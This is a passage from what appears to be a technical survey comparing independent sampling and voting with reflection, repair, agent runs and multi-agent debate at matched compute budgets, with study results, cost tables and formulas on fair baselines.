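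Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes with eight more responses, overriding a vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. When Ma and Zhang required six of the eight programs to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and didn't overturn any correct ones. The comparison doesn't establish that running code caused the improvement.

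### Agents whose outputs can't be voted on

Two good patches for the same bug can differ in almost every line, so voting by counting identical outputs is useless for most coding agents. The selector has to read the code or run it. Voting is still possible for agents that finish with a short answer. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) used it for agents that answered science questions, leaving out runs that ended without an answer.

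Choosing the right run from several can solve many more tasks than choosing one at random. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports 16 agent runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for each of two open Qwen models. Choosing a run at random solved 22.6% of the tasks with one model and 39.6% with the other. Choosing a successful run whenever there was one would have solved 51.4% and 65.6%. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More runs raised pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k runs, but the accuracy of the run finally chosen consistently lagged behind it. They call this difference a verification gap.

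A good selector can come close to the score of a perfect one. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task. Some model calls then rejected weak patches, and others compared the remaining ones in pairs, all without seeing the grading tests. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks, the selected patches solved 76.4%, and a perfect selector would have reached 79.0%. Most of the remaining failures were therefore tasks for which the agent had produced no working patch, and doubling the runs to 16 raised the upper limit by only 0.2 points.

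Their theory explains why even a poor judge can be useful. If a judge prefers the better of two patches slightly more often than chance, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over repeated comparisons becomes more reliable as more are added. Rerunning a fixed set of unit tests doesn't help in this way, because a bad patch that passes once will usually pass again. Repetition also can't make up for information the judge lacks. On patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the selector recovered only 24% of the gap between one run and a perfect choice. This rose to 40% when Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave it access to the project's files.

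A system that uses model calls to read answers and choose among them is no longer a plain model as defined here. But it is often the simplest sensible baseline for open-ended outputs, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing systems that hold several rounds of discussion against one that draws independent samples and uses a single further call to read them all. The budget should include the judging calls. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, comparing each pair of patches once gave 75.5% at \$0.97 per task, and comparing each pair three times gave 76.2% at \$1.10.

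Independent attempts are also a useful baseline for long agent runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents on the Elo scale, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. It proves that if a system keeps the best of its independent attempts, its rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. One long session is justified only if the agent learns enough from its earlier work on the task to improve faster than that. In the paper's results, agents with larger budgets did better when the tokens were split among more parallel sessions.

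### Setting up a fair sampled baseline

The plain model and the scaffold should have the same verifier, and neither should use the hidden tests that decide the final score. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false acceptances in their experiment only because they graded programs with more tests than they used to select them. If they had used HumanEval's original tests for both selection and grading, every incorrect program that passed would have counted as a success.

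Researchers should also state the temperature and choose it to suit the number of samples they plan to draw. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts help only if they differ. A baseline of 100 samples at 0.2 or a single answer at 0.8 would be weaker than it needs to be. If the provider fixes the temperature, researchers can report that value. They should also say how they handle responses with no readable answer. Ma and Zhang and Bahuguna left them out of the vote, but the tokens in those responses still count toward the budget.

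A pass@k score should never be compared with the score for a single submission. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, comparing the 79.0% for eight runs with the 67.0% for one would suggest a gain of 12 points, but the system that had to choose a patch gained 9.4. If a scaffold submits one answer, its baseline should submit one too, chosen by a vote or by a verifier that both sides can use. Researchers who report pass@k for the scaffold should also report it for the plain model at the same $k$, along with the cost of each side's attempts.

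## Do reflection, repair and search beat fresh attempts on the same budget?

When a model makes independent attempts, it can't learn from one before starting the next. Many scaffolds instead have a single model build on its earlier work. In reflection, the model criticises its answer and writes a new one. In repair, it debugs a program using error messages. In search, it develops several partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. All three need extra calls, and the same money could buy more fresh attempts.

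### Correcting an answer without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested reflection with only the model's own judgement to guide it. GPT-3.5 answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its prompt. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 75.9% with one call to 74.7% after two rounds of review, which took five calls. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 GSM8K problems. Reflection did worse than a single answer in all three comparisons, so the score of five independent answers hardly mattered.

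Earlier studies had reported gains on the same question sets, but their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. This is weak evidence for reflection, because random guessing with the same help would do nearly as well. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random guess among the remaining options would fix half the errors in two tries and reach 87.9%.

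Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

A simple formula from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, explains why reflection so easily does harm. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

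$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy has four right answers for every wrong one, so revision raises its score only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. To do that, the model has to recognise its errors. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, asked GPT-4 to judge answers to questions from five datasets. On GSM8K it accepted 99% of the right answers but also 84% of the wrong ones, and on HotpotQA it accepted 97% of the wrong ones.

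Those models are old, and revision seems to do less damage to newer models' answers. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B critique and revise their answers to 60 hard mathematics problems. Across the two models, revision gained two correct answers, one of which replaced an empty answer, and lost one. It raised DeepSeek's score from 46 to 48 but nearly doubled its cost, from \$0.051 to \$0.096 per problem.

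### Repair and search against more samples

Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Reflexion could produce ten answers with nine reflections between them, while the plain model took a vote over 20 independent answers. Voting won on four of the five question sets and roughly tied on HotpotQA. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when it could check its answers against the known solutions, but a plain model with the same check would also beat voting by a wide margin.

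Revision is more promising for programs, because running a program produces information that the model didn't have. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counted each first draft and each repair as one sample and compared repair with the same number of fresh programs, using the same unit tests to pick out a working one. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair of each did 1.05 times as well as with fresh sampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well. Writing more drafts made it more likely that at least one was close enough to fix.

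A repair takes more tokens than a fresh program, since the model has to read the faulty code and explain the error. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a token budget and found the same trends. They also found larger gains on harder problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 at competition level, although that figure is the best of many settings and comes from only 60 problems. The quality of the explanations limited how well repair worked. When human programmers explained the bugs instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

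The clearest exception Wang and colleagues found was Tree-of-Thoughts, a search method in which one prompt proposes the next steps of a solution and another judges which are worth pursuing. On Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, it beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4, even at equal budgets, but lost to voting with GPT-3.5. Its success depended on the judging, since accuracy dropped steeply when the program discarded steps at random. With GPT-4 still proposing steps, replacing it with GPT-3.5 as the judge cut the cost of 100 puzzles from \$159.87 to \$33.53 and lowered accuracy from 76% to 72%.

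Voting is a weak baseline for this puzzle, though. A few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24, so the baseline could have sampled from a plain model and kept any expression that passed. We can't tell from the lead over voting how much of it would remain against that baseline.

### Retry, warming and escalation

The HumanEval study in *AI Agents That Matter* used baselines of this kind, in which a program keeps calling a model until its code passes the example tests supplied with the problem:

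- Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero, where its answers still vary somewhat.
- Warming also allows five calls, but raises the temperature from 0 on the first to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- Escalation makes one call to each of four models, from cheap to expensive: Llama-3 8B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4.

Kapoor and colleagues compared these with Reflexion and two other scaffolds. LDB debugs a program by following its execution step by step, and LATS combines reflection with a tree search. They ran each system five times, at April 2024 prices:

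| System | Mean accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | \$1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | \$2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | \$2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | \$0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | \$3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes and debugs) | 93.3% | \$6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | \$2.19 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | \$134.50 |

Warming matched the best version of LDB for less than 40% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. Reflexion cost twice as much as a single answer and scored slightly lower. LDB with the cheaper debugger does not look wasteful, since it cost less than warming and came within about two points of it.

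Better tests may explain part of the baselines' lead. The baselines used the examples supplied with each problem, whereas the settings listed for Reflexion and LATS include tests that the model writes for itself. HumanEval also left little for debugging to improve, since GPT-4 failed only about 17 problems on its first answer. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that such methods might prove useful on harder tasks.

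The ranking held up reasonably well with the June 2023 versions of the GPT models. Warming scored 90.6% for \$3.88, and the GPT-4 version of LDB scored 91.2% for \$9.31. Escalation did better than before, scoring 87.6% for \$0.42, while a single GPT-4 answer scored 86.5% for \$2.94.

### Two dollars per contest problem

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, studied the question with harder problems and a full agent. They used 216 problems from the three main difficulty divisions of Codeforces, a programming contest site. The contests took place after the models were released, so the problems couldn't have been in their training data.

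For each problem, they spent up to \$2 in one of three ways:

- Independent calls, each of which asked for a complete C++ program and saw nothing of the others.
- One run of SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software engineering, in which the model could write files, compile, run and debug in a terminal.
- Three separate runs of SWE-agent, with a third of the money each.

A second comparison instead limited the number of calls to 50 per problem. A problem counted as solved if the Codeforces judge, which runs hidden tests, accepted any program the method produced.

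Independent calls solved the most problems at every level of spending, with all three models, including OpenAI's o3, and in all three divisions. They also did best for a given number of calls, so the agents' longer, more expensive prompts can't fully explain the gap. Caching had already reduced the cost of rereading those prompts. The gap narrowed only slightly as budgets grew.

Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 read the agents' logs and classify their failures. The most common, at 19.3%, was choosing an algorithm too slow for the problem. Others were repeatedly making small changes to the same idea (7.4%), ineffective debugging (7.0%) and missing a mathematical insight (6.7%). They did not classify the failures of independent calls this way. A fresh attempt can also miss an insight or choose a slow algorithm, so only the repeated small changes and the ineffective debugging point clearly to a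 problem with working in sequence.

### Success per dollar

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. Suppose that one attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of other attempts. A budget of $C$ dollars buys $C/c$ attempts, and the chance that they all fail is

$$(1-p)^{C/c} = \exp\!\left(-C\cdot\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}\right).$$

Since $C$ is the same for every method, the best choice is the method with the largest value of

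$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}.$$

Mixing methods doesn't improve on this. The logarithms of the failure chances add up, so each dollar moved to a method with a lower value contributes less to the total. (The argument treats attempts as divisible, which is reasonable when the budget is much larger than the cost of one attempt.)

If a call costs \$0.05 and succeeds 20% of the time, and an agent costs \$0.40 and succeeds 60% of the time, the call scores $-\ln(0.8)/0.05 \approx 4.5$ and the agent $-\ln(0.4)/0.40 \approx 2.3$. Eight calls cost as much as one agent run, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. To match the call's score, the agent would have to succeed 83% of the time at the same price, or cost about 21 cents at the same success rate.

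The right measure depends on the goal. "Cost of pass", $c/p$, is the expected spending if you keep trying until something works. A hypothetical better agent that costs \$0.25 and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost of pass of 28 cents, slightly worse than the call's 25 cents. But on a fixed budget of 25 cents, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, while at least one of five calls succeeds only 67% of the time. Someone who can stop at the first success and cares about the average bill might therefore prefer the calls, but the agent is the better choice for a single fixed budget.

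The rule also applies to the length of an agent run. On one of the problems, Dong and Shigida found that an agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call included a longer history than the last. If the agent's chance of success rises more slowly than the cost, it eventually becomes cheaper to abandon the run and start again. This remains useful for tasks that only an agent can do.

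### How many submissions did each side get?

The contest judge chose among the independent attempts, so their score is pass@k. The agent could also submit more than once, which matters because comparing a pass@k score with a single submission would be unfair. It was prompted to submit a program as soon as it had a candidate, without needing to test it first, and not to give up until the judge accepted one.

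Both sides could therefore submit repeatedly, but Dong and Shigida don't report how often either did. Fifty independent calls could send up to 50 programs to the judge. An agent with 50 calls used some of them to edit files and run tests, so it probably submitted fewer. But the agent saw the judge's verdict on each failed program, while the independent calls were given no information about earlier failures. Submission counts would let readers compare the methods at an equal number of submissions.

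The result therefore applies where checking a program is reliable and uses none of the budget. It doesn't show which method produces the better single program. Testing that would require one submission per method, chosen using only the examples in the problem statement, and some wrong programs would pass those examples.

The worked example has a different weakness. It assumes that a call succeeds 20% of the time on every problem. If the call instead succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the others, eight calls solve only 49% of the problems, compared with the agent's 60%. Dong and Shigida acknowledge that a mix of methods can be best when problems differ in this way. For example, a developer might make a few calls first and send only the unsolved problems to the agent.

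They also tested only one agent framework, and say that one designed for contests might do better. But drawing many independent samples might also have worked better at a higher temperature than the 0.5 they used where the provider allowed it.

### Why a second answer resembles the first

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of results like these. They compared sets of up to eight independent answers with chains of up to eight answers, in which the model saw one or all of its earlier answers. When the number of answers was the same, the independent ones generally did better on 30 contest mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. They then tested three explanations.

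Independent attempts could use a vote or tests to select an answer, while a chain returned its last one. Giving the chains the same selection narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The chains' longer prompts didn't explain the gap. When Gu and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without it.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. Answers within a chain resembled one another more than independent answers did, and models thought for much less time once they could see an earlier solution. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly failed the same test, and its fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical. On the mathematics questions, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find the problems in its previous answer.

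Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers but not the number of tokens. The chains produced less reasoning per answer, so their deficit might be smaller if both sides generated the same number of tokens.

### Where sequential work wins

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that fresh attempts take a lot of compute when each has little chance of success. Reaching an even chance of solving a problem takes 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and 693 at 0.1%. A method that makes progress from one attempt to the next can avoid this growth.

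Feedback can save a lot of compute on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds only 11% of the time, so starting afresh after each failure takes about nine attempts on average, or 93 steps. If the model learns immediately whether each step worked and can redo the ones that failed, the average is 12.5 steps. This assumes that the feedback is reliable and that mistakes can be undone.

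Software engineering often comes close to this. To fix a bug in a large project, a model has to find the relevant files, and a single call without them can't compete, however many times it is repeated. The fair comparison for a long agent run is then several shorter or simpler agent runs, each starting from scratch.

*Kevin* (2025) provides a good example of sequential work winning. It concerns GPU kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. For each of 100 tasks, a model wrote 128 kernels, either as 128 single attempts or as 16 separate chains of eight. Within a chain, the model saw its earlier kernels and the results of running them. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel, and the average speed of the fastest correct one relative to standard PyTorch code:

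| Model | 128 single attempts | 16 chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, without extra training | 54%, 0.42× | 57%, 0.53× |
| The same model, trained on single attempts | 73%, 0.70× | 82%, 0.85× |
| The same model, trained on chains (Kevin) | 76%, 0.65× | 82%, 1.10× |

Chains beat fresh attempts for all three models, even the one trained on single attempts. Selecting the best kernel was realistic, because a developer can check it against the original code and time it. The budgets were equal in kernels but not in tokens, because the model had to read the earlier attempts in a chain before writing later ones. For the untrained model, chains produced correct kernels for only three more tasks. Kevin's gain in speed was much larger, but Kevin was trained to use this kind of feedback.

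Sequential refinement has also beaten independent attempts without outside feedback. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared refinement with independent voting on GPQA-Diamond, using an open Qwen3 model and budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Refinement led by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget. Both methods had to use their full budget, which may have prevented the short, low-effort revisions that Gu and colleagues observed. Splitting a small budget among several independent answers also leaves few tokens for reasoning in each. The result covers a single model on 198 questions, so it justifies testing both methods at a given token budget more than expecting refinement to win.

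Agents can't make fresh attempts at some tasks because they can't undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Yang and colleagues tested such tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where actions have lasting effects. The agent had to work in sequence, but adding reflection made it worse. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews.

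Results also depend on how well an agent manages its budget. Zhou and colleagues' *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* introduces a programming contest in which tokens, local tests and elapsed time all draw on one pool of credits. Leading agents struggled to balance the three, so a sequential method may do worse than its budget allows simply because the agent doesn't know when to test, continue or stop.

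## Does discussion between models beat a vote on the same budget?

Gu and colleagues found that a model that can see its earlier answers tends to repeat them. Developers hope that several models reading one another's work will catch more mistakes. On questions with a fixed answer, the natural baseline for such a discussion is a vote over independent answers.

The three common forms of discussion are debate, mixture-of-agents and role-playing. Debates usually run for two or three rounds and end in a vote, as in the study by Choi and colleagues, or in one more model call.

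A mixture-of-agents arranges model calls in layers. In the first layer, several proposers answer independently. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a combined one. In the last layer, a single aggregator combines the previous layer's answers into the final one. Three layers of five proposers plus the aggregator make 16 calls. Prompts include only the previous layer's answers, so they don't keep growing as they can in a long debate.

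Role-playing gives each agent a different job. In Tran and Kiela's version, two solvers answer the question, a fact extractor lists the key entities and constraints, and a skeptic points out pitfalls and other ways to read the question. A final call combines their work.

### What messages can add

Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that a single agent should do at least as well as a group. Let $C$ be everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and let $Y$ be the correct answer. In a multi-agent system, the agents write messages $M$ on the basis of $C$, and the final answer depends on those messages. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how far knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the agents write $M$ from $C$ without access to $Y$, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

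$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

A summary of a case file can leave out a clue, but it can't contain evidence that the file lacks.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose the best way of choosing an answer from the messages is wrong 30% of the time. An agent with the full context could write those messages itself and choose the same way, so it can also reach an error rate of 30%, and perhaps lower.

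The theorem assumes a reader that makes full use of the context, but a real model can overlook a fact in a long document. Tran and Kiela represent this with a damaged context, $\tilde{C}$. The messages still can't hold more information about the answer than $C$ does, but they may hold more than $\tilde{C}$, in which case a group could do better than one agent.

Extra computation can also help without adding any information. For example, a question asking for the product of two large numbers contains everything needed to answer it, but a model is more likely to get it right if it writes out the working. Discussion might be a good or a poor way to use that computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all receive the same prompt, and stresses that the theorem doesn't rank debate and voting at equal tokens, so experiments are needed to compare them.

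### One long answer against a discussion

Tran and Kiela used questions from FRAMES and four-hop questions from MuSiQue, which require linking four facts. They tested four models, Qwen3-30B, a 70B DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with caps of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question. In their debate, two agents answered, criticised each other and left the decision to a final call. The table averages accuracy over the eight pairs of model and question set:

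| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

Discussion clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither side produced useful reasoning under such a small cap, and the Gemini groups could also exceed it. From 500 tokens up, the single agent led on average, but by less than a point at the two largest caps. The 1,000-token cap probably limited debate more because the agents had to share the tokens.

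Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue was an exception to the averages, with debate beating the single agent by 3 to 5 points at every cap of 500 tokens or more. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering, debate's lead shrank to between 0 and 3 points.

The baseline here was one long answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a vote would have done. It may also have underestimated the benefit of debate, because the debaters ran at temperature zero, and copies of one model have little to disagree about at that setting unless their prompts differ.

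Some correct answers did get lost between agents. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a pipeline in which each agent passes its work to the next. When both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single agent got right. In 23 of those cases, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the pipeline got right.

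They also tested damaged contexts, using Qwen3-30B with a cap of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the pipeline. At 70%, the pipeline won. Masking tokens gave a similar reversal, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences did not. The reversals support the theoretical exception, although corrupting 70% of a context's tokens is extreme.

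### A result in favour of discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, did compare discussion with a vote, and discussion won. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and tried many settings of each method. These were the best:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
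|---|---|---|
| One answer | One call | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | Four agents, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five proposers, four layers | 71.4% |

Wunderlich and colleagues measured compute as estimated running time, using formulas for the time spent on arithmetic and on moving the model's weights out of memory. They call the budgets comparable, meaning that each method could use up to about 20 times the compute of one answer. The winning settings didn't all use the same amount of compute, but voting had stopped improving at around ten samples, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap.

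Sampling error is a bigger concern, because each score has a margin of about three points either way. The margin for the difference between two scores depends on how often both systems get the same questions right. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's working assumption that results in such comparisons correlate at 0.5, the interval for mixture-of-agents' lead over voting runs from just below zero to 5.5 points. Debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

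Picking the best setting on the test questions also favours methods with more settings to try. Voting has only the number of samples to adjust, while debate has the number of agents and rounds, and mixture-of-agents has the number of proposers and layers.

Mixture-of-agents settings were generally closer to the accuracy-cost frontier than the votes were. Some were also on the frontier with an 8B model and on BBH, a second set of reasoning problems. For budgets up to three times the cost of one answer, however, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting.

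They then swapped models between the two roles. With 70B proposers and an 8B aggregator, accuracy was 69.6%. With 8B proposers and a 70B aggregator, it was 52.9%, below the 64.3% that the 70B model scored alone, so seeing weak answers evidently lowered the stronger model's accuracy.

### Nine studies together

That study is the only one of the nine in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit whose average favours multi-agent systems over a sampled or budget-matched baseline. Across the 474 comparisons from the other eight, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below the baseline on average and failed to beat it 74% of the time. Results were similar in the 237 comparisons that involved debate among equals, where the average deficit was 3.5 points.

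Under the same assumption about correlation, 268 of the 474 individual differences were within sampling error, 171 were clearly negative and 35 were clearly positive. Of the 123 wins over a single answer, 53 vanished against a sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 had been clearly positive against a single answer, so most of them were never convincing.

The averages come from a selected group of studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five without a systematic search, and six of the nine were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving it out reduces the average deficit from 4.2 points to 2.9. Another reported the best baseline score across several runs, which overstates its baseline. In a sensitivity check, adding two invented studies with mildly positive results made the combined estimate inconclusive. The audit is good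 evidence that published gains often depend on a weak baseline, but we can't use it to estimate how often discussion works in general.

### The same first answers, with and without messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment isolates the effect of discussion more cleanly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 MMLU-Pro questions, and five agents debated for three rounds. The debaters' first answers were also the first five samples in the voting pool, so the two methods differed only after those answers.

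| System | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,172 | 40.8% |
| Debate | 19,571 | 56.7% |
| Vote over 16 samples | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 13,409 | 50.8% |

The vote scored higher than the debate and used fewer tokens. The interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but doesn't prove that voting is better. Voting only on the debaters' first answers would have scored 0.8 points lower than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse than voting on the same budget, scoring about 7 points lower.

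Debate appears to gain 16 points over a single answer, but part of that gain comes from formatting. The single call gave no readable answer on 16% of the questions, which counted as wrong, while only about 4% of the calls in the debate had that problem.

Debate also made agreement less informative. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so independent samples are the better choice for anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of confidence.

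To test whether the content of the messages mattered, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each one with a message about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length. With these placebo messages, the agents scored 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. On 250 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran a larger version of this test. Ten copies of a small model answered, revised twice and voted. In one condition they read each other's reasoning, in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the third they revised alone. On 1,017 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after debate, 63.2% with the unrelated reasoning and 61.0% when the copies revised alone. A single answer scored 25.6%, so a paper with only that baseline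 could have reported a 33-point gain from debate.

Debate scored lower than solo revision with all three models tested, on both GSM-Hard and a set of hard exam questions, and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two differences for Llama 3.1 8B were small enough to be chance. The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, which scored 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after solo revision. Its agents gave up a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' messages. The unrelated messages contained sound reasoning that might have helped with arithmetic or format, so they were not a pure placebo. The solo agents still did better than the debaters without that help.

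Reading other answers makes agents more alike. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen agents agreed on the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after solo revision. A standard formula gives the cost of this to a vote. If $K$ answers have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average varies as much as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. For debate to come out ahead, it has to make each agent accurate enough to compensate for the lost variety and for the extra samples the vote could have bought.

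### When each agent holds different evidence

The case for discussion is much stronger when no agent has all the information needed to answer. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. One bit gives no information about the answer, and neither do two. Independent agents can only guess, however often they vote, while agents that exchange their bits can always answer correctly.

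Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a less tidy version, based on a 1985 psychology experiment by Stasser and Titus. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates, scored on ten criteria. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. The other six favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 questions:

| System | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
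|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote over five partial views | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers from partial views | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 34,819 | 24.8% |

Debate beat a vote on nearly the same budget by 17 points. This is a real advantage over voting but weak evidence that the agents pooled their knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. The agents' partial views pointed to the wrong candidate, so more votes only made the error more certain, and anything that unsettled the agents would have raised their score. Placebo messages raised it at least as much as real ones. They scored 6.5 points higher than debate, but they used more tokens and the difference could be chance.

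The logs show why the real debate did so badly. The agents' first answers named the wrong candidate 79% of the time. When all five agents had chosen the same wrong candidate, an agent abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with placebo messages. The agents also shared too little of their private evidence. Every agent mentioned all of its evidence in only 12 of the 200 debates, and the group was right in only four of those 12.

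Larger trials have found the same weakness. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a benchmark of this kind. Groups with the evidence divided among them scored 30.1%, while single agents with all of it scored 80.7%. When one agent can read everything, the sensible baseline is a single agent with all the evidence. Discussion is easier to justify when the evidence is too long for one context, or when privacy or access rules prevent the agents from sharing the original evidence.

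### Why the studies disagree

Wunderlich and colleagues and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi both used Llama 3.1 and MMLU-Pro, yet mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points in one experiment and lost by about 7 in the other. Model size may explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it, because Wunderlich and colleagues also ran the 8B model, and some of their mixture-of-agents settings were on its accuracy-cost frontier.

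It probably matters whether the budget is measured in estimated time or total tokens. Chips can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but they have to load the model's weights again for each token they generate. Prompt tokens therefore count for less when the budget is measured in time, which favours systems that pass a lot of text around.

The two experiments also differed in answer extraction and tuning. Wunderlich and colleagues ended every method by having the model choose the most probable of the listed options, so no method lost a question because of a badly formatted response. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted unreadable answers as wrong, which could hurt a mixture-of-agents because it depends on a single final call. Wunderlich and colleagues tried many combinations of proposers and layers, whereas Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran one fixed design with 11 calls per question.

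Tran and Kiela use one long answer as the baseline, which neither MMLU-Pro experiment does. They also test models that can reason at length before answering, which the MMLU-Pro experiments include only in a 50-question trial by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Outside checks and different models

An outside check could make discussion more useful by blocking bad changes of mind. The formula for solo revision also applies to a round of debate, with $p$ as the share of agents that start out right, $r$ as the share of wrong answers fixed and $d$ as the share of right ones spoiled. If a verifier accepts a share $a$ of the changes to a right answer and a share $f$ of the changes to a wrong one, accuracy changes by

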